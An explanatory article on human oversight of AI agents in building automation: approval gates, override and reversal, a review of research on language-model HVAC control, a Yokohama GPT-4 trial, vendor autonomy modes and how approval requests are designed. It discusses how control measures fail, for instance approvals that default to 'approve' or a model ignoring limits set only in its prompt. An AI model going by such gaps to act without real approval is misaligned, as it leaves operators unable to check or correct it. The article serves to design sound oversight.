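# Human oversight of AI in building automation: approving, changing and reversing automated actions

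## What is an automated building workflow, and where can a person step in?

Building automation uses sensors, controllers and software to run a building's heating and cooling, lighting, doors, fire systems and power. The sensors, controllers and software make up a building automation system, which many vendors call a building management system. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classes these systems as operational technology, meaning computing that acts on the physical world, alongside transport and industrial control systems. Most modern buildings open with some form of building automation.

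An automated building workflow is a series of steps that leads from a reading or a complaint to a change in the equipment, with software doing some or all of the work. Examples include warming an office before the staff arrive and getting a technician to a failing pump. Most of these workflows have long run on fixed rules, and AI software can now propose or make changes too. EDPS (2025), the European Union's data protection supervisor, defines human oversight of automated decisions as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. In a building, intervening is the hard part, and whether a person can do it depends on where in the workflow they are involved and how fast the equipment responds.

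### The layers, from the bottom up

Sensors and actuators form the lowest layer. A sensor measures a condition, such as the temperature in a duct, and an actuator moves a part, such as a valve or a damper (a plate that regulates airflow). Each reading or command is called a point, a single value that software can read or write. The Whole Building Design Guide (WBDG) distinguishes analogue points, which vary continuously, such as a valve's position, from digital points, which have only two states, such as a fan's start-stop switch.

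Next, a local controller compares a reading with a setpoint, the value it has to hold, and adjusts an actuator to narrow the gap. It repeats this all day. According to WBDG, the larger controllers can run on their own if they lose contact with the management computers above them. A building can therefore keep its cooling running when its AI service drops out.

Supervisory control sets the targets for the local control loops. It holds the schedules for when equipment runs and in what mode, and it adjusts setpoints as weather and demand change. An engineer writes the logic for all this in plain language, as a control sequence, and an installer programs it. *Design and Application of Controls*, a handbook chapter from ASHRAE, the American engineering society for heating and cooling, acknowledges that a clear and complete sequence is very hard to write. The work requires knowledge of the hardware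 and "a knack for clear thinking and writing", according to the chapter.

Fault-detection software reads the same points and searches them for signs of broken equipment, such as a cooling valve that leaks when shut. It usually produces an alert or a diagnosis, which somebody then has to act on.

AI agents are the newest layer. An agent is a program, now often built on a large language model, that reads points and documents, works out an action and calls other software to carry it out. Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, reviewed 66 studies published up to March 2026 and concluded that the evidence supports such models mainly as "semantic and workflow layers" above the controllers. (HVAC is heating, ventilation and air conditioning.) One reason is that the agents in those studies were too slow for the fastest control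 loops. Control loops run on timescales from seconds, for a room damper, to several minutes, for sequencing chillers. In *ThermoLLM* (2026), a simulation study, a language model works at the slower end, issuing heating and cooling setpoints for five zones every 15 minutes. Software checks the values, and fixed rules take over at once if the plan is invalid, with no human approval at any step.

### One office and one proposal

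An office floor might have a single air handler, a large cabinet that holds a fan and a cooling coil. Chilled water runs through the coil, and a valve controls the flow. The fan pushes the cooled air through a branching duct to twenty rooms. A terminal box on each branch lets in more air when the rooms it serves are too warm and less when they are cool. Some boxes also have a small heating coil for rooms that get too cold. Systems like this typically serve fewer than 15 separately controlled zones, so a few of the twenty rooms share a box.

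The supply-air setpoint is 13 °C. Designers choose a temperature near this because air must be cooled to about 13 °C to condense out enough moisture for rooms kept near 24 °C to stay near 50 percent relative humidity.

On a mild morning, with 18 °C outside, an AI agent proposes raising the supply air setpoint from 13 °C to 15 °C. Rooms on the shaded side are getting colder air than they need, and their boxes are reheating it, so the building is using energy to cool the air and then to heat it. Warmer supply air would reduce this waste, and the coil would have to cool outdoor air by only 3 degrees instead of 5. But the air reaching the sunny rooms would be 9 degrees below room temperature instead of 11, so a room that needs the same cooling would need about 22 percent more air, and the fan would work harder to deliver it. ASHRAE therefore recommends raising the supply temperature in cool weather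 and lowering it in warm weather, when no room needs heat.

None of this requires AI. ASHRAE's *Addendum t to Guideline 36-2021* (2024), which amends its collection of standard control sequences, gives an example in which this same setpoint moves between 12 and 18 °C. The rooms send "requests", defined as calls to reset a setpoint or start equipment. Every two minutes, the software raises the setpoint's upper limit by 0.1 °C, or lowers it if enough rooms request colder air. A second rule lowers the setpoint as the weather warms. At 18 °C outside, the example permits anything up to 15.6 °C, so a conventional rule could have reached the agent's figure. An engineer approved the rule behind the two-minute steps once, at the design stage, and nobody approves each step. The agent may not follow a rule that anyone could have read beforehand.

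From sensor to valve, the proposal travels like this:

1. Sensors measure 13 °C in the supply duct, 18 °C outdoors and the temperature in each room. Controllers publish the readings as points.
2. The agent reads the points, finds several boxes reheating their air, and drafts a change: supply-air setpoint from 13 to 15 °C, until six in the evening.
3. The draft waits at an approval gate. Here the operator can **approve or refuse** it, or **edit** it, to 14 °C for instance, or to end at noon.
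4. Software checks the accepted command and writes the new value to the setpoint.
5. The air handler's controller finds the duct air 2 degrees colder than the setpoint and sends a lower signal to the valve actuator.
6. The valve closes from, say, 50 percent open to 35. Less chilled water flows and the supply air warms.
7. Over the following hours the rooms respond. Throughout this time the operator can **override** the agent, by commanding a different setpoint or by taking over the valve itself.
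8. Afterwards the operator can **reverse** the change by restoring 13 °C.

Step 4 can be elaborate. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes an agent on a real air-handling plant that dries the air for a test chamber. Every command the agent issues goes through one piece of code, which checks whether the point is on an allowed list, whether the value is in range, whether a person has recently written to the plant, and whether the change is too large or too soon after the last one. If the code allows the command, it writes the value and reads it back. It logs every command, including those it refuses.

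### What each intervention needs

Requiring a person's approval works only when the building can wait for it. Delaying a supply-air setpoint change by an hour wastes some energy and does little else, but the proposal can become outdated. If the afternoon reaches 24 °C, the standard sequence would call for 12 °C, so a morning request for 15 °C would no longer be a good idea. The operator has to see the current value, the proposed value, the reason for the change and any reasons against it. Here, the most likely reason against it is humidity. Under one option in the ASHRAE addendum, the permitted supply temperature falls as the outdoor air gets more humid, and it drops below 15 °C once the outdoor dew point (the temperature at which moisture starts to condense) passes about 14 °C. The approver needs permission to release or refuse the command, but doesn't need to be able to move the valve.

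Editing happens at the same point as approval but requires more knowledge, because the operator has to know what changing the value to 14 °C would do, not just judge whether the proposed 15 °C is acceptable. The software must also allow the change and rerun its checks on the new value, since people mistype.

An operator has to override an action quickly to limit its consequences, because the equipment keeps running while the operator works out that something is wrong. Live readings help, but alarms may come late. In buildings that monitor room humidity under the ASHRAE addendum, a room slightly over its dew-point limit triggers the lowest level of alarm only after six hours, and a room more than 1 °C over triggers one after two hours. If the warmer supply air makes a meeting room clammy at ten in the morning, an operator who relies on alarms might not hear of it until four in the afternoon.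 Access is also stricter than for approval, because the operator's command has to outrank the agent's. Common building protocols arrange this through numbered command priorities.

An operator can reverse an action later than they can approve or change it, provided that someone kept a record. The operator needs to know the old value, what changed it and what else has changed since, and needs write access to the same point. Restoring the old value of 13 °C takes seconds, and the valve follows within minutes. The rooms take longer to recover, and people have already been uncomfortable in the clammy meeting.

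### In the loop and on the loop

Approval and editing put a person "in the loop", which means the process waits for that person to act. Override and reversal put a person "on the loop", where they supervise a process that runs without waiting for them. Flowable, a workflow software vendor, adds that an approver is accountable for one specific decision, while a supervisor is accountable for all the decisions the system makes.

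Supervision of this kind is easy to install, but it can easily become a formality. According to the glossary of t2informatik, a software company, it requires that people understand the information, have time to react, and can actually stop or correct the system. The office with the six-hour alarm doesn't meet the time requirement, however well its override button works.

Writers also use the labels loosely. In one NIST example of a human in the loop, a sensor reports a forced door and a guard goes to look, so only the person acts. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) finds the phrase used for everything from trivial monitoring, to a single action at the end of a process, to involved interaction between person and machine. A gate can also work without a person. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026), which studied general software automations and not buildings, distinguishes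 workflows in which a model's output directly triggers an external action, those in which a programmed condition must be met first, and those in which a person must approve first. A box marked "check" in a workflow diagram could represent either a programmed condition or a human approval step.

### Why one arrangement does not suit every action

A useful test is to ask what happens if the person never answers. With the supply-air proposal, the setpoint stays at 13 °C and the building wastes some energy. For other actions, the consequences of not answering are very different.

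Suppose the agent drafts a work order telling a technician to inspect a leaking cooling valve. If nobody responds, the inspection is delayed by a day or so, which is usually harmless, and no equipment moves until a technician arrives. For diagnosis and maintenance, Neubauer and colleagues limit the model to recommendations and leave the action to a technician or engineer. Human review at this step takes little effort and catches many mistakes. Editing is most useful here, because the operator may know that a contractor replaced that valve last week.

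Whether a person should approve a setpoint change in advance depends on its size and how often such changes occur. A one-off move from 13 to 15 °C is worth reviewing. Approving each two-minute step of the standard sequence would mean 300 decisions in a ten-hour day for one air handler, and no operator would read them all. For small, frequent changes, the only realistic arrangement is a person on the loop, who monitors the system and can intervene.

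The same distinction applies to doors, where the stakes are higher. When an employee presents a badge, a door controller checks the credential against the access server's records, unlocks the door and logs the attempt, as NIST describes. A person couldn't approve every swipe and doesn't need to, because someone has already decided whom the badge lets in. But if an agent proposes unlocking the server room for a contractor without a badge, a person who knows who is standing there has to approve it first. Overriding or reversing the action would come too late, because a stranger can walk in within seconds and relocking the door doesn't remove them. If nobody responds, the door stays locked and the contractor has to wait.

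Smoke control should not wait for a person's approval, because it would be dangerous if nobody responded. Smoke causes most fire deaths, according to ASHRAE's *Fire and Smoke Control*, and engineers often use a building's ordinary ventilation to hold it back, so the office's air handler may have to shut down or switch to a smoke mode. The Code of Massachusetts Regulations' *System response time* rule requires activation to begin immediately after an automatic or manual command, and the system to be fully operating before smoke exceeds the level the designers allowed for.

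In smoke control, a person steps in after the automated action rather than before it. Fairfax County, Virginia's *Guidelines for Smoke Control Systems* (2025) require both automatic and manual activation, a firefighters' panel with manual override, and a warning on that panel within 200 seconds if equipment fails to confirm that it is working. The corresponding Massachusetts rule, *Fire-fighter's smoke control panel* in the Code of Massachusetts Regulations, reserves the panel for the fire department, so the person who steps in is a firefighter, not the building's own operator. Fairfax County accepts a building automation system for smoke control only if it is safety-listed specifically for that use.

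## How much authority does AI have in buildings today?

In the published research, language models mostly make recommendations, and a person decides what happens to the equipment. Companies now sell agents that can act without human approval. Honeywell, one of the largest suppliers, has kept that feature turned off, and its competitors don't publish how many customers use theirs.

### What researchers have let a model do

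Neubauer and colleagues reviewed 66 papers on language models in heating, cooling or building energy, and only 15 of them deal with control. Nearly half (32) deal with energy modelling, where an engineer can catch the language model's mistakes before anyone uses the result. The team searched Scopus, an index of peer-reviewed research, on 1 April 2026 for papers from 2023 onwards. The search returned 142 records, and they kept the 66 that reported an evaluation of their own.

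One reviewer then coded each paper for its evidence, its readiness for use and its division of responsibility between model and person. The responsibility scale has four levels. The examples below use the office floor and air handler from the previous section.

| Level | What the model does | What the person does beforehand | Example | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human decides | Recommends an action | Decides, then carries it out | The agent suggests 15 °C and the operator types it in | 62, together with the next level |
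| Human reviews | Produces code, a report or a set of values | Checks it before it takes effect | The agent drafts the change and it waits at an approval gate | (see above) |
| Autonomous, low risk | Issues commands where little is at stake | Nothing | The agent writes 15 °C to the controller itself | 4 |
| Autonomous, high risk | Issues commands that affect safety | Nothing | The agent starts emergency ventilation | 0 |

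None of the four papers at the third level reports a trial in a working building. One of them describes DARLIN, a system that applies its cooling setpoints directly, but only in a simulated office.

The zero in the bottom row probably reflects, in part, restraint across the field, which is how Neubauer and colleagues interpret it. But 12 of the 15 control papers used only simulations, and researchers who never connect a model to a real boiler rarely have to decide whether it may shut one down. One hospital study is presented in its paper as a field study, although the methods section describes a simulation tuned to match the hospital's chillers. It reported a saving of 1.9 percent compared with an expert's way of running them.

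No paper described a system that was ready for routine use, which required sustained or repeated operation in a real building under human oversight. Three described "near-term" systems, which had worked in their intended role but needed more field testing, integration or clearer governance. The other 63 were research only.

Four papers report pilots, which are short trials in real buildings. Two of them cover the same trial, so there were three deployments. Those two papers are also among the three in the near-term group. The third describes a tool that extracts data from the documents of 13 buildings and controls no equipment. Members of the review team disclose that they co-wrote that paper.

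These counts are poor evidence of what current models can do. The papers stop in March 2026, and the largest group used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, models from 2023 and 2024. One pilot, a system for asking questions about a building's sensors, stayed in the research-only group because its model could process only about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) at a time. Neubauer and colleagues note that newer models can take in a large building's full list of points along with its manuals. The shortage of field data is a more durable finding, because switching to a better model doesn't supply a season of measurements from a real building.

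The review does not count every field trial. It leaves out preprints and vendors' systems, so it may miss failed deployments as well as advanced ones. Its pilots do not include the agent in *Narrow and Deep*, which writes commands to a real air-handling plant. The review covers only language models, so it also excludes most trials of software that corrects faults, as well as Google's data-centre cooling, where an earlier kind of AI acts within preset limits.

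### One winter in a Yokohama office

The trial behind two of the three near-term papers took place in a 322 m² office in Yokohama, Japan, with seven heating and cooling units. Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Office-in-the-Loop*, describe how Mitsubishi Electric and its partners ran it with 30 office workers, about 19 of whom were in on an average day. It ran from 15 January to 9 February 2024 and again from 26 February to 8 March. That makes 38 calendar days, some under the AI's settings and some under the ordinary controls. (The figure of about 7.5 weeks in the review includes the gap.)

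Every two hours during the working day, a program sent GPT-4 a prompt. It gave each unit's current setting, estimated electricity use and nearby room temperature. It also included the outdoor temperature, the sunlight and the workers' comfort votes, from −3 (cold) to +3 (hot), and listed earlier settings with what had happened in the two hours after each one. GPT-4 replied with a setpoint for each unit or an instruction to switch it off. In a second version, an image model also described a floor map that showed where people were and which areas were warm.

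GPT-4 did not always give the same answer. In an early test with made-up room temperatures, only about 30 percent of its answers ranked the rooms consistently. The team therefore ran each prompt ten times and used the most frequent answer. They also gave the model a permitted range, such as 18 to 26 °C, but only as an instruction in the prompt. Neubauer and colleagues recommend setting limits in code outside the model, so that they apply even when the model does not follow the prompt.

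In Yokohama, operators rather than code double-checked the AI's settings for safety, and someone entered them by hand. Sawada and colleagues write that the AI could "autonomously determine optimal HVAC settings", but it did not apply them itself. This is the first level on the review's scale, where a human decides. Checking and entering the settings by hand was practical because there were only 35 a day, in five rounds of seven. The team chose two-hour steps because a large room warms slowly.

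The workers had less control than the operators. They could use the thermostats and vote, but a vote only influenced the next round of settings. Votes were scarce early in the morning, when few people had arrived and the office was likely to be at its coldest. Without the floor map, the model could not distinguish an empty area from an occupied one where nobody had voted, so it could switch off the heating with people sitting there. On one February day, when it was 1 °C outside and there were no votes from an area by the windows, the model kept that area's unit at 20 °C because the map showed people there.

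The trial shows that a person can check a model's settings for several weeks without the arrangement breaking down. Sawada and colleagues do not report how often an operator changed or refused a setting, so it is unclear how many bad settings the checks caught.

### How much of the 47.9 percent is the AI?

The office used 82.4 kWh of electricity a day for heating and cooling under its ordinary controls. It used 42.9 kWh a day, or 47.9 percent less, on the 13 days when GPT-4 worked without the map, and 53.6 kWh, or 35 percent less, when GPT-4 had the map. The map showed where people were, and some of the extra electricity used with it may have gone to heat that those people wanted. Comfort, measured by how far the votes were from zero, improved by about 26 percent in both versions.

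Mild weather doesn't explain the saving. Sawada and colleagues used a regression to adjust for outdoor temperature and the number of people in the office, and estimated that the version without the map saved 49.5 kWh a day (95 percent confidence interval 41.4 to 57.6). The unadjusted difference is only 39.5 kWh. Since the adjustment makes the effect larger, the AI probably ran on colder days than the ones it was compared with.

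The bigger problem is the baseline, in which the ordinary controls held 23 °C all day in automatic mode. The AI could set a lower temperature and turn units off, and by the fourth round on 7 March it had switched off four of the seven units and set the other three to 20 °C. A caretaker told to set 20 °C and turn off the units in warm corners would also have saved a good deal of electricity, but the trial didn't compare the AI with a caretaker or a strong conventional controller. Sawada and colleagues cite a two-month trial in another office in which model predictive control, software that forecasts how a building will respond and picks settings accordingly, cut heating and cooling energy by 40 percent. The two percentages come from different buildings and shouldn't be ranked, but a saving of this size doesn't require a language model.

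The trial also covered only one room in one winter, and the team did not randomly choose which days to use the AI. It is good evidence that this arrangement used less electricity than a fixed 23 °C setting, but how much of the saving came from the model's decisions is still unknown.

The team later gave the records of the same 13 days to newer models and estimated how much electricity the office would have used under each. They estimated that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have left the heating on more often and used 15 percent more electricity than GPT-4, while OpenAI's o1 would have used 5 percent less. These figures are rough because the method assumes that every unit matters equally. Still, an operator who has learned to trust one model's settings may get noticeably different ones after a supplier's update, even if nothing else in the building has changed.

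### Honeywell's third mode

Commercial suppliers offer AI systems with more authority than the researchers tested. In October 2026 Honeywell Technologies launched Forge Cognition, a platform that adds AI agents to a building's existing heating, security and power systems. According to Climate Control News' *AI platform for facility operations* (2026), customers can run it in manual, semi-autonomous or autonomous mode, and operators can override it at any time.

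Honeywell's chief technology officer, Suresh Venkatarayalu, gave a narrower account in *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell* (Lichtenberg, 2026): "We have not opened up an autonomy right now." He expects people to stay in the loop for perhaps two to three years, after which each customer will decide when to switch. A buyer who read only the launch coverage could reasonably think all three modes were already available.

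The most detailed pilot is at the chip maker Nvidia's Voyager headquarters building, which has about 750,000 square feet (70,000 m²) of space. The pilot covers about 900 pieces of equipment and began with alarms. Venkatarayalu said that 90 to 95 percent of alarms in Voyager's security and access system were false, and that eight or nine people on every shift spent their time clearing them. Honeywell trained one of Nvidia's open models to separate real alarms from false ones, and it claims up to 90 percent fewer unnecessary alerts.

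The 90 to 95 percent figure refers to security and access alarms, while the reduction refers to alerts from the building management system, so one can't be subtracted from the other. The reduction also doesn't count real alarms that the model wrongly dismissed as noise. Suppose a system raises 1,000 alarms a day, of which 950 are false. Removing 90 percent of the false ones leaves 95 of them among 50 real ones, which a small team could handle. If the model also discards one real alarm in ten, the team misses five real alarms a day, but the reduction in false alarms is still 90 percent.

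AI that sorts alarms has some authority even though it moves no equipment, because people will look last, or never, at whatever the model has marked as noise. Honeywell sensibly lets operators open every alarm the model has sorted and mark whether they agree. Those marks could be used to calculate a disagreement rate for a working building, but Honeywell has not published one.

Energy was the second target. The agents broke the building's utility bill down by floor, zone and time of day, and flagged zones where the heating followed a fixed threshold of about 58 °F (14 °C) all year. Honeywell and Nvidia have identified possible savings of close to 10 percent, but Lichtenberg says they have not achieved them yet. The Yokohama figure, by contrast, is for an actual drop in electricity use.

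Honeywell is running further pilots at two of its own campuses, a hotel in Dubai, a shopping mall in Singapore and Vanderbilt University in the United States, according to Climate Control News.

### Willow and other suppliers

Willow, a company that sells software for running large buildings, lets customers decide how much authority its AI agents have. *Willow live in 47 countries* (Climate Control News, 2026) describes two kinds of agent that the company announced in September 2026. Workflow Agents filter out low-value alarms, look for the cause of a problem across several systems, and write and assign work orders. Control Agents act on the equipment, for example by testing it or adjusting it to the number of people present. A customer can have a Control Agent submit each recommendation for approval, let it act alone, or choose something in between.

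The company says every agent comes with approval thresholds, a human override, a rollback function and a full record of its actions. The same thresholds apply to other companies' agents that connect through Willow. After each action, the software checks whether it achieved its goal. How well the approval, override and rollback controls work depends on details missing from the announcement, such as who sets the thresholds and which actions can be undone.

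Dallas-Fort Worth International Airport saved nearly $4 million in a year with Willow's software, according to the company, by resolving problems the software had found, delaying equipment replacement and reducing unplanned maintenance. Willow describes predicting failures as the first step and acting on them as the second. The airport's savings came from the first step, so they don't show how well the software performs the second. Willow also says its new agents are live in 47 countries, but that figure doesn't show how many buildings let a Control Agent change a setpoint without human approval.

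The announcement is also right that a wrong setpoint in a hospital or an airport has real consequences, which can differ from one room to the next. Neubauer and colleagues list comfort setpoints among low-stakes commands. That is reasonable in an office, but a 2-degree change could matter a great deal in an operating theatre. A customer who lets an agent act alone on "temperature" across a whole hospital has therefore approved both low-risk and high-risk actions with one setting.

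Other suppliers entered the market in 2026 with less evidence behind them. Noda launched agents for commercial buildings in July and pitched them partly as a response to the shortage of building engineers, according to Russo (2026) in *Noda Launches Agentic AI for Commercial Building Operations*. R-Zero sells software that connects to an existing building management system, then finds and ranks wasted energy. It signed up 5.5 million square feet in about three months, according to Climate Control News' *Adding AI layer to BMS* (2026), although the software may not be running in all of that space yet. Intel, which uses agents in its own facilities, wants software that "acts autonomously" while human judgement stays at the centre of all decisions, but this is possible only if someone has settled which decisions the software must never make alone.

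All of these products need a system to connect to. According to NIST, 60 percent of US commercial buildings over 50,000 square feet (about 4,600 m²) have a building automation system, but only 13 percent of smaller ones do. In most of these smaller buildings, an agent has no central system to control, regardless of how much authority the owner wants to give it.

### The missing rejection rates

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published figures on how often operators reject, edit or override an AI system's actions in a working building. Operators checked settings in the Yokohama trial, Voyager has its agreement marks and Willow keeps a record of every action, so the raw data should exist in at least two of the three cases. Neubauer and colleagues recommend that every deployment at least keep a log of overrides, among other things, but they don't ask anyone to publish it.

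A rejection rate would also be hard to interpret without knowing how the rejected and accepted actions turned out. If operators reject 2 proposals in 100, the other 98 may have been sound, or the operators may have stopped reading the proposals.

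## How should a proposed action be shown for approval or editing?

An operator can judge a proposed action only by what the approval request shows. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, has described one approval step for building controls in unusual detail. The work predates today's AI agents, and its correction methods use no AI, according to *Can AI or automation fix your building inefficiencies?*, an article in the trade magazine *Buildings*. The approval problem is still the same, because software proposes to overwrite a value in a running building and a person decides whether to allow it.

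### From fault flag to log

Fault-detection software normally can't write to the building automation system, so staff have to correct each fault by hand, and they often do it late or not at all. Lin, Pritoni and colleagues (2020), in *Can We Fix It Automatically?*, aimed to let the software make the corrections. They reviewed the literature, consulted ten specialists and chose ten problems that software can correct by rewriting a value. They left out failed actuators, which a software command can't repair.

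| Problem | What goes wrong | What the software rewrites | In the later field study? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong heating or cooling schedule | Equipment runs at the wrong hours | On and off times | Yes |
| Forgotten override | A short-term manual command stays in force | Manual or automatic status | Yes |
| Biased temperature sensor | Readings are always too high or too low | A correction to the reading, or a setpoint that depends on it | No |
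| Hunting | A valve, damper, fan or pump keeps swinging back and forth | The controller's tuning numbers | Yes |
| Rogue zone | A room constantly requests heating or cooling, often because of broken equipment | How many of its requests count | Yes |
| Wrong lighting schedule | Lights are on at the wrong hours | On and off times | No |
| Outdoor-air cutoff too low | The building stops using cool outdoor air too early | The cutoff temperature | No |
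| Room setpoints too strict | Rooms get more heating or cooling than they need | Room setpoints | Yes |
| Fixed or poorly adjusted duct pressure | The fan works harder than it needs to | Duct pressure setpoint | Yes |
| Fixed or poorly adjusted supply-air temperature | The building overcools its air | Supply-air setpoint | Yes |

Lin and colleagues call the first six "faults", because the building has departed from its intended operation, and the last four "opportunities", because the building could run better. Opportunities are harder to approve. To approve restoring a schedule, the operator compares it with hours they specified themselves. To approve raising the supply-air setpoint from 13 to 15 °C, as the agent in the office example proposes, the operator has to weigh the weather, the humidity and the needs of twenty rooms.

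Each correction follows the same steps:

1. The detection software flags a fault.
2. A correction routine identifies the value responsible and works out a new one.
3. The operator approves the change.
4. The software overwrites the old value in the building automation system.
5. A log records what the operator and the software did.

One software company built a screen that showed the variable's name, current value and corrected value. Operators could also switch correction on or off, interrupt it and look through past actions. The company added these features because operators might not trust software that writes to their controls.

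*From fault-detection to automated fault correction* (Pritoni, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes a later version in which the operator can either approve the recommended value or confirm that the current value is right, which makes it the new recommendation. This is a good way to prevent repeated false alarms. But if an operator hurriedly confirms a faulty value, the software will stop flagging it. The button for keeping the current value should state this consequence.

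### What the field study tested

Pritoni and colleagues tested seven of the ten corrections between late 2019 and early 2021 in four buildings, two in Berkeley, one in Vancouver and one in Atlanta. The buildings had control systems from three manufacturers and about 225 pieces of equipment in total. The testers first checked that the software could write to the values it needed. They then found a real fault, created one or assumed one, recorded what the software detected, ran the correction and watched the equipment.

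All seven corrections eventually worked in at least one building, without harming the equipment or the occupants. In one test in Vancouver, a room's setpoint was lowered from 21 to 19 °C at 5 p.m. The software restored it to 21 °C at 11 a.m. the next day, and the room warmed up again.

Two early tests of the schedule correction failed because control systems store schedules differently. For example, some start the week on Monday and others on Sunday. In one test, the testers deleted a Friday schedule in July, and the software could not restore it until 21 August, after a code update. If the software and the control system start the week on different days, an operator could approve new hours for Friday and the system could apply them to Thursday. The software should therefore read the value back after writing it and show the operator the result.

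The correction for hunting was only partly automatic. The software moved a valve slightly, measured the response and calculated better tuning values, which the facility manager then typed in. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's later overview, *From Fault Detection and Diagnostics to Automated Fault Correction and Control Optimization*, shows the software sending the values itself after a second successful test.

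The study gives no energy figure for the corrections because a precise estimate was outside its scope. The Berkeley site kept the supply-air and duct-pressure routines, which had run for over a year without complaints from occupants. Pritoni and colleagues write that these routines worked more efficiently than the old controls. The 9 percent saving that the laboratory often cites is for organisations that use fault-detection software and make the corrections by hand.

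The study also does not show whether operators can tell right proposals from wrong ones. The testers had created every fault that the operators corrected through the approval screen, so approving was always correct. A fair test would include some wrong proposals and count how many the operators refused. Pritoni and colleagues say that future tests should combine detection and correction, because false alarms would then reach the correction step.

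### When the building changes before the approval takes effect

Lin and colleagues found that time can pass between detection and approval, and between approval and the moment a device in the building collects the command. The value that triggered the proposal may have changed by then. One company's software reads the value again just before writing the correction. If it no longer matches the value in the request, the software cancels the correction and records why. The company also gave commands an expiry time, in case the building lost its connection to the cloud service that issued them.

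Suppose the agent proposes at 9 a.m. to raise the supply-air setpoint from 13 °C to 15 °C. At 11 a.m., the operator's colleague lowers the setpoint to 12 °C because a meeting room feels clammy. When the operator approves the proposal at 2 p.m., the software finds that the setpoint is no longer the 13 °C recorded in the request and cancels the change. Without this check, the approval would have raised the setpoint by 3 °C and undone the colleague's correction.

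Now suppose that nobody touched the setpoint but the afternoon reached 24 °C, which is too warm for a 15 °C setpoint. The software reads the expected 13 °C and still writes 15 °C, because re-reading the setpoint only shows whether someone has changed it. To check whether the reasons for the proposal still hold, the software also has to re-read the outdoor temperature, the humidity and the number of boxes reheating their air.

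An exact match is also too strict for a value that changes often. Every five minutes, the Berkeley supply-air routine lowered its setpoint by 0.06 °C for each request for cooling, or raised it by 0.12 °C if there were none, so a proposal that waited ten minutes for approval would usually have failed the check. The operators approved that routine once, at the start, and reviewed its results from time to time. For a single large change to a moving setpoint, a tolerance of perhaps half a degree would be more sensible.

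A proposal can change after an operator approves it. Apache Airflow, a widely used open-source program for running automated workflows, includes a review step for AI agents. According to its *Human-in-the-loop (HITL) review for agents*, recent versions store a digital fingerprint of the output that the reviewer read. If the agent has to run again and produces a different output, the software requests another review. A building agent needs the same rule. If an operator approves 15 °C and the agent then recalculates and arrives at 16 °C, it needs a new approval.

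### What the request should contain

Approval gates are now common in agent software outside building automation. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent systems in commercial or public use and found that 15 ask for approval of individual actions. LangChain, a company that makes tools for creating AI agents, describes one such gate in *Human in the loop*. The software pauses before any action on a list and lets a person approve it, edit it or reject it with feedback. A fourth option, "respond", lets the person answer a question from the agent.

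For the supply-air change, a complete request might look like this:

| Item | What the operator sees |
|---|---|
| Setting | Supply-air setpoint, air handler 1 |
| Current value | 13 °C, read at 9:00 |
| Proposed value | 15 °C until 18:00, then back to 13 °C |
| Reason | Several boxes are reheating cooled air |
| Expected effect | Less cooling and reheating, but sunny rooms need about 22 percent more air |
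| Main risk | Damp rooms if the outdoor air becomes humid |
| Valid until | 10:00, or sooner if it is warmer than 18.5 °C outside |
| If nobody answers | The setpoint stays at 13 °C |

The limit of 18.5 °C is roughly where the standard sequence would stop permitting 15 °C.

**Command or predicted effect.** The Berkeley screen showed the command. Jessica Granderson, who leads the laboratory's buildings research, described to Buildings an example message that includes a reason. It says that a room's cooling setpoint is 66 °F (19 °C), lower than recommended, and offers to return it to 68 °F (20 °C). That is enough for a simple correction. For a rogue zone, the command might be to change the number of ignored requests from 0 to 2. Few operators would see from the number alone that the air handler would stop responding to a room that may really be too warm, or that the leaking valve that caused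 the trouble would still leak.

A predicted effect isn't enough by itself either, because the prediction usually comes from the same software that proposed the action. The operator needs to see both the action and its predicted effect, labelled as a prediction, on the screen where they respond. In recent versions of Airflow, a reviewer can approve an agent's output from a general list of pending tasks, but the output appears only on a separate chat screen.

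**One action or a whole plan.** When an agent proposes several actions at once, LangChain by default lists them together and asks for a decision on each, but it recommends that new agents use a mode that pauses each action separately. In a building, the choice should depend on whether the actions rely on each other. For example, the agent might also propose a higher duct pressure to deliver the extra air that the sunny rooms would need. If the operator approves the first change but refuses this one, those rooms may overheat. The agent should therefore put both changes in one request with one answer, and make a separate request for a lighting change proposed at the same time.

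Separate answers can also cause an action to run twice. LangChain warns that if a reviewer sends several answers together and one is invalid, the other actions can run while the screen still lists them as pending. If the reviewer then answers again, those actions run again. Requests should therefore give the final value rather than the change. Setting the supply air to 15 °C twice does no harm, but raising it by 2 degrees twice from 13 °C takes it to 17 °C.

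**Who may approve.** Pritoni and colleagues interviewed seven software providers and two facility managers. Owners and operators were uneasy about outsiders changing settings remotely, especially in military and healthcare buildings, and the interviewees suggested that on-site staff should confirm each correction. For the office's supply air, the operator on duty is enough. A hospital might want both an engineer and a clinician to approve a change in an operating theatre. GitLab's *Approval Human In The Loop Node (HITL)*, a plan for an approval step in software development, allows the step to require either any one of several approvers or all of them. If only one is required, the first to respond may be the person who knows least about the room.

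The time limit on an approval request should depend on how quickly the reasons for the change can go out of date. A supply-air change based on the morning's weather may be wrong by lunch, while a corrected Friday schedule may be right for months. Airflow's review step has no time limit unless the designer sets one, and its documentation uses 30 minutes and four hours as examples.

Systems differ in what they do when nobody answers an approval request. LangChain leaves the request pending. Airflow's review step stops the task with an error when time runs out. For other approval steps, Apache Airflow's design document *AIP-90 Human in the loop* lets the designer choose a default answer in advance. Sample code in Tessl's *airflow hitl*, a guide to those steps, selects "Approve" if nobody answers.

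If an unanswered request counts as approval, the approval step only delays the action while people have a chance to object. That may be reasonable for a small comfort change during working hours, but overnight, when no one responds, every action goes ahead. For most building changes, an unanswered request should leave the current value unchanged. The log should also record "no answer" separately from "approved", or the owner will later believe that a person checked the change.

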